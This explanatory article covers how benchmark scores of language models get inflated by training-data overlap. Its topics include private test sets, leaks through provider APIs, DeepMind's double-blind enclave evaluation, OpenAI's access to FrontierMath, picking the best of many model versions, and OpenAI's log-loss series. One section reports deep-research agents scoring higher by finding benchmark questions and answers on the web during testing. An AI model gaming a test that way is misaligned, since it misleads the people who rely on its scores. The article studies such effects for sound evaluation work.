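# Telling capability from training-data overlap when language models are tested on private data

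## What counts as overlap, and why a private test set does not rule it out

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Researchers find out what such a model can do by giving it a benchmark, a standardised test with fixed material and a fixed scoring rule. Benchmarks also influence the direction of AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces a long slump in the field partly to poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987, and its revival to ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, in 2012.

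A high score is good evidence of ability only if the model has not, in effect, already practised on the test. Developers collect training text from much of the public web, which also contains many benchmarks, discussions of them and their answers. Overlap is any relation between training text and test material that raises the score without raising general ability. Contamination is the narrower case in which the training text contains the test items themselves, exactly or nearly so. The natural remedy is a non-public test set, which is test material that its holder has not published. This works well against contamination but rather badly against other kinds of overlap, as a small example shows.

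Suppose a group of teachers wants to test language models on school mathematics. To save time, they create their 500 questions by rewording problems from published textbooks. One textbook problem reads: "A farmer packs 7 crates with 24 apples each, then sells 50 apples. How many apples are left?" The teachers change it to: "A library fills 7 shelves with 24 books each, then lends out 50 books. How many books are left?" The answer to both is 118. The teachers keep their questions on a computer with no internet connection and show them to nobody.

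The imaginary teachers take less care than the makers of real private test sets, so the overlap in their example is easier to see. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school mathematics questions that the company Scale AI built as an unpublished counterpart to the public benchmark GSM8k. The annotators saw three GSM8k problems and then wrote new ones of similar difficulty, with no help from a language model.

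### Training, accuracy and log-loss

Training begins with pretraining, in which text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next at each point. Training then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because text that a model predicts well takes less space to store.

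Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet very useful as an assistant. Later training uses example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives a slightly different account, in which pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Overlap can enter at either stage, because a set of practice problems for reinforcement learning can contain the problem about the farmer's apples just as easily as a web page can.

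Researchers report two kinds of result on private material. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, and it usually describes a model after later training. Log-loss needs no questions at all, only text. It is the average negative log probability that the model gives to each next token:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the sum runs over all N tokens. A lower log-loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of log-loss, e^L.

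The last three words of the library question are "books are left". If each word is one token, a model might give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in turn after "How many". The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.22. Their average, the log-loss, is 0.84, and the perplexity is e^0.84, or about 2.32. The model was therefore roughly as unsure as if it had been choosing each time among 2.3 equally likely tokens. If the question had been in the training text and the three probabilities were 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, log-loss would drop to 0.06 and perplexity to 1.06, even though the model had learned no more mathematics.

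Overlap raises accuracy only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, so having seen the question does not help a model that would have reached 118 anyway. But it lowers log-loss on every token it makes easier to predict, including those about the shelves and the library. Log-loss also describes only the base model, since, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) gives a current example of log-loss on private text. It examines a series of 13 OpenAI base models, which the company tested on held-out data (data deliberately left out of training) from its own codebase.

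### The ladder of overlap

The kinds of overlap form a ladder, with a word-for-word copy of the test item at the top and general practice at the bottom. For the library question they would look like this:

| Kind of overlap | What the training text contains | Does secrecy block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact item | The library question, word for word | Yes, unless the set leaks |
| Near copy | The library question with "bookcases" for "shelves" | Only if the copy came from the private set |
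| Semantic duplicate | The textbook's apple problem | No |
| Same source | Other exercises from the same textbook chapter | No |
| Practice on the task | Thousands of other word problems with worked answers | No |

Keeping a test set private can keep its exact questions out of training data. The library question exists on one computer, and no crawler can collect it unless it leaves that computer. But private sets do leak, sometimes during testing, when testers send the questions to a model provider's servers. A question can also match published text by coincidence. If one of the 500 questions is "What is 15% of 80?", somebody has surely published it already, even if the teachers never shared their copy.

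Near copies differ from the test item in small ways. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) classes some of them as syntactic contamination, where the training text and the test item differ by a simple change of form, such as an added prefix. Such changes offer little protection against memorization. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on mosaic memory, in which a model can piece together a memory of a passage from several partly matching versions of it. Whether secrecy helps depends on which text came first. It stops anyone from making a near copy of the library question. But if the teachers had changed only the apples to pears, the near copy would already have been in print, and secrecy could not have prevented the overlap.

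Semantic duplicates are training texts that give the same content as a test item in other words, so they can be hard to find by matching text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from MBPP, a public benchmark of short programming tasks. One task asks for a function that turns a nested list into one plain list. The training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, contain a function that does the same job. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the function in the training data calls itself on each inner list, so the two have hardly a line in common. The paper uses a broad definition under which a training item counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. A more general problem with the same method therefore qualifies.

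A reworded problem therefore still resembles the original, even if a program that compares strings can't detect it. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *MathArena*, that altered test problems still rest on the same reasoning. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that removing a question from the training data may leave behind fragments of its solution, discussions of it and synthetic data that resemble it. The textbook problem, for example, probably has a solutions page and a few forum threads.

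Keeping a test private also makes overlap harder to remove. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers commonly delete training text that shares long strings with a known benchmark. Developers cannot do this for questions they have never seen, so if the textbook's wording happens to be close to the teachers', nobody can filter it out. A company that tests models on its own private code is better able to remove overlap, because it has both the test material and the training data.

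Sharing a source is a weaker relation between test and training text, and it is harder to notice. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports near-duplicate questions within and across public benchmarks, in some cases because a single document had supplied material for several of them. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts that AI agents take in machine learning tasks, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan in which one of the most common kinds of leakage was having samples from the same source in both the training and test data. In the textbook's chapter, every exercise might need one multiplication and one subtraction. A model that has learned this pattern has an advantage on the teachers' questions even if the apple problem was missing from its training text. Private code has the same weakness when its programmers also publish open-source work with the same naming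 habits and comment style.

The loosest form of overlap is practice on the same kind of task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) include any use of knowledge about the test at training time. For example, a developer may put question-and-answer templates into the pretraining data, or choose a data mixture by looking at benchmark scores. They say explicitly that this is not malpractice, and treat it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. It still distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it. Keeping the test questions private does not prevent this, because the form of a test is seldom secret. School word problems have a familiar form, and GSM1k deliberately copies the style of GSM8k, so practice for the public GSM8k also prepares a model for the private GSM1k.

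Whether practice counts as overlap depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Nobody calls it cheating when a child gets better at word problems by working through a thousand of them. The practised model's score is likewise a fair measure of its skill at school word problems, but it is too high as a measure of general mathematical reasoning, and the size of the excess can't be determined from the score alone.

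### Looking answers up during the test

All of this happens before the test and affects the model's weights. An agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as searching the web, may also find an answer during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, grade such finds by severity. In the mildest case, the search returns only addresses that point to the benchmark. A worse case is a page with the question's wording or its source passage, and the worst is a page with both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, a public set of medical questions, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research got 97.5% right when it had found the answer on a page and 84.4% when it had found only the benchmark's metadata. They estimate that such finds inflated scores by up to 4% across the benchmarks they studied.

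The teachers' secrecy only partly prevents an agent from looking up answers. No web page contains the library question, but an agent that searches for its numbers might find the textbook's solutions. A simple fix is to run the test without an internet connection, but this doesn't remove overlap between the test and the training text. A good score on an offline test is therefore no evidence that the training text was free of overlap.

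Repeated testing is a separate problem. A developer can score many versions of a model on the same hidden questions and keep the best one. *BAITBENCH* treats this selection as a leak through the evaluator rather than through the data.

### One gain, two causes

Suppose now that a model scores 60% on the teachers' set and its successor scores 75%. In the simplest account,

gain in score = gain from ability + gain from overlap

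and the left side, 15 points, is all that anyone observes. Ten points of ability and five of overlap would produce it. So would fifteen points of overlap alone. So would twenty points of ability and minus five of overlap, if the second developer had filtered its training text more thoroughly. The score cannot settle which, and every check on overlap has to bring in an assumption from outside.

The assumption can easily be false. Also testing both models on the original textbook problems, to see whether either does better on the published wording, can miss a model that relies on memory. This comparison assumes that overlap helps only with the originals. If having read the problem about apples also helps with the version about books, both scores rise, the difference between them stays small, and the overlap goes undetected. Searching the training data avoids this mistake but assumes that the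 search can match the two versions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show how much the choice of what counts as overlap can affect the interpretation of a result. They compared 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 19 points on GSM8K, after controlling for pretraining compute. When they gave every model the same additional training on mathematical problems, the lead shrank to half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. They concluded that the original lead came mostly from more practice on such problems, rather than from progress in mathematics. That conclusion depends on the additional training having been enough to make up for the older models' lack of practice.

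The sum above is a simplification because its two terms affect each other. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k, and one explanation they offer is that a model that can already solve a problem gains little from having memorized it. If that is right, the same page of training text could add many points to a weak model's score without raising a strong model's score at all.

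### When memory is legitimate

Some of what a model remembers should count towards its capability, such as multiplication tables, the number of days in a week, and the names and arguments of functions in public software libraries. Programmers want a model to remember those functions, so a lower log-loss on private code that comes from knowing them reflects something useful. But the log-loss can also be lower because the private files open with a well-known open-source licence that the model can recite, and that reflects very little useful ability.

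*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) separates unintended memorisation, the information a model keeps about a particular dataset, from generalisation, its knowledge of the process that generated the data. Knowing that 7 × 24 makes 168 is generalisation, while knowing that the answer to the library question is 118 is unintended memorisation. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that repeating a specific fact from the training data takes no generalisation, but accepts that there is no clear boundary between the two. Some memorisation even supports generalisation. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) cites earlier work in which memorisation helps models with rare examples, where there are too few cases to reveal a pattern.

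A workable way to judge something a model remembers is to ask whether it would help with new problems of the kind the score is meant to represent. The times table would help, the number 118 would not, and the habits of one textbook's author fall somewhere in between. Spiesberger and colleagues call the in-between case shallow generalisation, where training on duplicates of some benchmark items improves results on that benchmark's other items but mostly fails to help on related benchmarks.

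A model that has memorised test questions may still have the ability they test. Phi-2, a small model, did 6% worse on the private GSM1k than on the public GSM8k, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the public set, but it still solved more than half of the private questions.

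## How test sets are kept unseen, and how they leak

Phi-2's lower score on GSM1k is informative only because Scale AI had kept the questions out of circulation. The organisers of a discussion at ICLR, a machine learning conference, argue in their announcement that if a model has never seen a benchmark, "contamination becomes impossible by design". This is nearly true by definition, but the condition is hard to meet because somebody has to run the model on the questions, and other people have to write the questions, pay for them and look at the scores.

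### Who holds the questions and who holds the model

Test makers use four main arrangements, which differ in who has to trust whom.

| Arrangement | Who holds the questions | Who holds the model | What each must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished set run by its owner | The owner | The developer, unless the model's weights are public | The owner trusts the developer not to keep the questions, and the developer trusts the owner to score fairly |
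| Public set with a hidden part | Everyone has the public part, and the organiser has the rest | The developer or competitor | Competitors trust the organiser to guard the hidden part and not to favour anyone |
| Internal company corpus | The company | The same company | The company trusts its own filters, and outsiders trust the company |
| Hosted evaluation in which neither side sees the other's material | The evaluator | The developer | Both trust the machine that runs the test and whoever vouches for it |

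Scale AI runs its leaderboard, SEAL, on an unpublished test set. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) reports that Scale AI also blocks models that may already have seen its prompts. Keeping a test set private is much safer when a model's weights are public, because the set's owner can download the model and test it on a private machine. The imaginary teachers could do this on their disconnected computer.

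Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, keeps part of each test set hidden. Competitors see their scores on the public part while they work, but the final ranking depends on the hidden part. OpenAI tests base models on its own codebase, so the text never has to leave the company, but nobody outside can inspect it.

### Questions on a provider's servers

When the model's weights are secret, testers normally have to use its API, the interface through which outside programs send text to the provider's servers. If the teachers test a commercial model this way, the provider receives the library question and the other 499 in readable form, and its server may log them. If an engineer later adds the logged conversations to the training text, the next model will train on the question. The log doesn't contain the teachers' answer key, but it does contain the first model's answer, which is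 probably right for a problem this easy.

Truong and colleagues compare testing a language model with the SAT, the American college admission test. SAT candidates can remember only a limited amount of the exam, whereas every call to a language model gives the provider the full question. Providers respond with contracts and zero-logging policies, under which they do not store what testers send. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, accept that these measures have long kept test prompts confidential, but object that the measures depend on trust and that a leak could happen by accident.

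### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that relies less on promises. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a setup in which the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

The test runs inside an enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its working memory. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. If the cloud company inspected the memory of its own machine, it would find only scrambled data. The chip also derives a private key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and uses this key to sign a hash, a short fingerprint of all the software it has loaded. An outsider can use the signed report, called an attestation, to check that the enclave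 is running the expected program before sending it anything.

One party launches the enclave and can switch the machine off, but has no other privilege. Both parties then check the attestation, after which the developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its prompts over encrypted connections. Each must also approve the other's code. Either side can black out parts of its own code to protect any trade secrets, and a tool then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both parties, as agreed.

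AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used this procedure to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The prompts came from a reserved part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the consortium MLCommons, that no model had ever processed. They covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used the procedure with its own prompts. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, had organised a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, but it used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

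The pilot showed that two organisations can run a secret test on a secret model. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so it adds no evidence about Gemini's abilities. How well it protected the prompts depends on several assumptions. The enclave's guarantees assume that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, and the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI accepted the setup although it could not inspect all of Gemini's code, some of which was proprietary and too hard to rewrite. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that its fingerprint matches, because each build needs Google's private signing keys.

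AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, but for fewer things than with an API. A forgotten log on an ordinary server could not expose the prompts, and anyone leaking them deliberately would have had to subvert the enclave. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and say the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review. The largest models will also need many enclaves working together, whereas Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor.

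An enclave protects questions only after someone uploads them. If the author of a prompt has already sold a similar one to a company that trains models, the enclave's encryption does not prevent the leak.

### Contractors who write for both sides

Most organisations hire data companies to write some of their test questions. These companies hire annotators to do the work, and they also sell training data to developers. Truong and colleagues raise this concern about Scale AI, which supplies training data and also runs private tests. Its clients' models might do well on those tests because their training data contained tasks that follow the same pattern.

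A test question can leak without anyone stealing it. Suppose one of the teachers also works evenings for a data company, which asks for fifty word problems with worked solutions. The teacher remembers the library question and writes one about a bakery that fills 7 trays with 24 rolls each and sells 50. The company passes it to a developer as training data. The teachers' file has never left their computer, but the training data now contains a semantic duplicate of one of their questions, and neither the teachers nor the developer can detect it.

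Contracts are the usual precaution against leaks. For example, MLCommons had data providers write the AILuminate prompts under strict rules on confidentiality and originality. Such rules can forbid an annotator to sell the same prompt twice, but they seem less able to stop anyone from reusing an idea. Truong and colleagues present such reuse as a risk but do not measure how common it is.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

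A developer can also have access to a test because it paid for its creation. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions to all but a reserved set. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role, which it did not have when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the arrangement.

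OpenAI had the FrontierMath problems but had verbally agreed not to train on them, according to a comment by Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The reserved set, which would have 50 problems, was meant to provide a check that does not depend on this promise. OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a proper test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. His objection has some force, because a developer with only the statements could still pay mathematicians to solve them or collect practice material on the same topics.

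Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and kept part of it more secret than the earlier tiers. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, but not to the other 53. Of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, it had the statements and solutions for 28 and neither for the other 20.

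If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others. Epoch AI has published enough data to compare the two groups for three models. The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count a problem as solved if the model solved it in either of two runs. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

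| Model and tier | Solved, of problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Solved, of reserved problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, every model did better on the problems OpenAI had never received, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed no evidence of overfitting. The three rows are not fully independent, since related models took the same 48 problems. The 20 reserved problems may also be easier, and scores for models from a developer with access to neither group would help to settle whether they are.

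The difference in Tiers 1–3 is in the opposite direction. Epoch notes that it is not statistically significant, but with only 53 reserved problems, the 95% margin of error on a 10-point difference is about 15 points. The result is consistent with either no advantage or a 20-point one, so the reserved set is too small to rule out moderate overlap.

Epoch's tests also had to run on OpenAI's systems. When the API kept timing out, Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 by hand on the ChatGPT website. The statements of the 20 reserved problems have therefore been on OpenAI's servers, and whether they have stayed secret depends on how the company handles its logs.

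A model can also find a published shortcut to a problem, which no agreement about access could prevent. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known the preprint existed.

Epoch AI has set different terms for a newer set of unsolved problems. It sells access to the programs that check solutions, but commits in *FrontierMath* to giving nobody exclusive access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) goes further by making the questions public. These 68 problems, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, were all unsolved as of August 2026, so there were initially no answers that could leak.

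### Selecting what works without seeing a question

A developer can fit a model to a test it has never seen simply by asking for scores often enough. Suppose a company has 27 versions of a model, each of which would get 60% right on an endless supply of questions like the teachers'. On one particular set of n questions, their scores will scatter around 60% with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

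where p is the true success rate. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about two standard errors above the mean, so the company can expect its best version to score around 64%. With 50 questions instead of 500, it could expect about 74%. Real versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which makes the effect smaller, but it doesn't vanish.

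Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Users keep making up new questions, so there is no fixed test to memorise.

When a developer tests several versions of a model and keeps the winner, luck can raise the winner's score, and so can voters' preference for a style, such as long and cheerful answers. Testing the winner on new questions from the same source removes the effect of luck, but the next voters will probably share the preference. A developer that keeps the winning versions will therefore gradually drift towards that style, and the new questions won't reveal it.

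Kaggle deals with lucky scores by ranking competitors on data on which they received no feedback. An enclave can also withhold feedback if the parties agree that only the evaluator receives the score. FrontierMath is more exposed because OpenAI has the solutions to 237 problems in Tiers 1–3. Even if none of the problems entered the training data, OpenAI could in principle score as many model versions on them as it liked.

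Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models in which the test maker sets a rule and the developer responds to it. In one, by Braverman and Garg, achieving the best balance between accurate classification and the resources spent on gaming it requires some randomness in the scoring. For language models, this could mean changing the hidden set, so that the same model gets a slightly different score each time. In another, by Ederer and colleagues, the test maker randomises the weights it gives to different skills, which pushes the developer to work on all of them. This beats every transparent scheme only under certain conditions, including that the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the test maker about its own strengths.

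### What outsiders lose

Keeping a test private protects its scores from leaks but makes them harder to check. Truong and colleagues point out that with a fully private test such as SEAL, researchers can't reproduce the result, study which questions a model gets wrong, or verify a claim that the questions weren't in the model's training data. This matters more when the test's owner sells to some of the companies whose models it ranks. When private leaderboards rank models differently, outsiders have no way to find out why.

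When few people can read a test's questions, errors can go unnoticed, as happened with FrontierMath. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a corrected version, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Public benchmarks contain errors too, but anyone who finds one can report it, whereas only 12 FrontierMath problems are public.

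According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), correcting the answer key raised all models' scores and left their rankings much the same. This is mild evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the faulty answers would have lost marks when Epoch corrected them.

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues want to keep a test's content private and make its design public. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches, and the method of combining marks into a score. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT works this way. Its owner keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Some people they discuss would publish everything and keep expanding the test, while others would give up reproducibility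 to protect the score.

The compromise seems right for contamination, since knowing what a test measures doesn't reveal its questions. It helps less against practice on the task, because a developer can use a detailed specification to decide what kind of training problems to buy, just as a publisher can use one to decide what to put in a book of SAT exercises. The line between content and design is also unclear for scoring. Truong and colleagues count the method of combining marks as content to hide, yet they also want the public to know how scores are produced.

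### Does hiding a test keep it useful for longer?

If public tests go stale because their questions end up in training data, hidden ones should stay informative for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this effect in 60 text benchmarks and did not find it. They studied saturation, the point at which a test can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. Their index compares the highest score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth highest, s₅:

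S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the top five scores are closer together than chance variation would explain, R is small and S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. Public and private benchmarks had similar values. A benchmark's age and test set size predicted saturation most consistently, with older benchmarks and those with smaller test sets more saturated.

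The finding about secrecy rests on very few cases, since 56 of the benchmarks were public and only 4 were private. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated, so a random choice of 4 would include no saturated ones about 6% of the time. This means that if benchmarks are counted only as saturated or not, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold even if none of the private ones had been saturated. The study therefore fails to show that hiding a test helps, but it doesn't rule out a benefit.

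The index also depends heavily on how SE is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a test with n questions had only √n, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the results. If the best model scores 90% on a 500-question test and the fifth scores 85%, the index is high (0.77) when the test is treated as having about 22 questions, but very low (0.003) when all 500 are counted. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them remained in the same category. Part of the link between test size and saturation therefore comes from the formula itself, which includes test size.

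Even a perfect measure of saturation would be little help in detecting contamination. The best models may have similar scores because the answers were in all their training data, or because they can all do the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation can reflect real mastery and that their analysis does not identify its cause.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good example of an unpublished test on which scores approached the maximum mainly because models improved. The record was 19% until GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on the corrected problems, even though OpenAI has exclusive access to its share of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then had a reported score of 98%. The corrected tier has 41 unpublished problems, so if the score covers all of them, the model missed only one and must have solved nearly all the problems held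 back from OpenAI.

Contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated. If one developer trained its model on the 500 questions and that model scored 95% while the fifth-best model scored 60%, the index would be close to zero, and the test would seem to separate the best models very well.

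## Reading a fall in loss on private text

A test made of questions stops being informative once the best models answer nearly all of them, as happened with FrontierMath Tier 4. Log-loss on plain text stays informative for longer, because a model can keep assigning slightly higher probability to the correct next token until only the unpredictable part of the text is left, such as a programmer's choice between two equally good names. Nobody knows in advance where that limit lies. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that log-loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

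Laboratories have practical reasons to track loss on private text. A 500-question test gives 500 results, whereas a few hundred files of code give hundreds of thousands, one for each token, and nobody has to write or mark answers. Laboratories need only a base model to measure loss, so they can do it before spending anything on later training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

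A company's own code works well as private test text because it is plentiful, it has not been on the public web, and predicting it is close to the work that programmers want from a model. But it is only one kind of text, and it may be less new to a model than an unpublished novel would be, because code follows public conventions, relies on public libraries and often includes passages copied from elsewhere.

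### OpenAI's series

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-loss of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5 (2022). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives three of the values. The other two columns here follow from them.

| Model | Log-loss | Perplexity | Space to store a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 179 kB |
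| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 164 kB |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 137 kB |

The last column shows how much space the code would take up if a compression program used the model's predictions. With the later model, the code would take up about a sixth less space than with GPT-4. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics with this later model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published their analysis at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted a line with one bend to the series, leaving out one point, an unreleased internal model. In their fit, log-loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

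The figure of 0.022 a year averages two rather different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period up to February 2026. It then hardly changed, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that the new improvement starts with GPT-5.3. So the series looks more like an early drop, a long plateau and a steep fall than like slow progress that sped up, and "seven times faster" depends a good deal on where the first line begins.

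A plateau followed by a descent has a fairly ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the forum user gw, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud in similar terms. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another very large training run of three to four months. gw does not claim certainty, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis, which would be a good test of the idea. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve of loss against compute as the older ones, OpenAI simply trained bigger models. If they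 lie below it, something else improved, perhaps the method or the data.

### Loss fell faster, but capability scores did not speed up

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while two capability indices, ECI and MCI, do not. ECI, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. If pretraining had suddenly started improving much faster, one might expect these indices to turn upwards too.

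Overlap could produce this pattern. If the newer models had seen much more code resembling OpenAI's, their loss on it would drop steeply while their results on everything else continued as before. METR proposes a different hypothesis, which has had less review than its usual reports. It suggests that models differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens, a skill that log-loss doesn't measure. Citing OpenAI's post, overfeed.news reports that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, does not lower the model's perplexity. Under METR's hypothesis, models released in 2024 and 2025 may have improved mostly by reasoning at length, and those of 2026 mostly in pretraining, so capability rose steadily while loss stayed flat and then fell.

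In Lorica's example from the flat stretch, GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

The steady indices are therefore compatible with overlap but are not much evidence for it. The mathematical results are evidence against the most sceptical reading, that the fall in loss came entirely from overlap, because having seen code like OpenAI's does not help a model prove new theorems. These results show that ability rose, but not how much of the fall in loss came from ability, especially since later training probably contributed to the results too.

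### Rival explanations

An overlap audit, in which OpenAI searches its training data for text that matches the held-out code, would greatly narrow the possible explanations. So would a loss curve for the same models on public text. Neither Raschka's commentary on the chart nor the overfeed.news summary mentions an audit or a public curve. Both are short, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI reported neither, but they contain no published result that would rule out overlap. At least five explanations remain, and several may be true together.

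| Explanation | Why loss on the private code falls | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Better modelling | The model predicts unfamiliar text of all kinds better | Measure loss on many kinds of text newer than the training data |
| More code in training | The model has had more practice on code | Train two models that differ only in their share of code |
| Public code resembling the private code | The model has seen similar files | Search the training data, then recompute the loss without the matching files |
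| Changed tokenizer | The same text now consists of more tokens, each easier to predict | Convert to bits per byte |
| Small sample | A few files have a large effect on the average | Report the loss file by file and repeat the test on new files |

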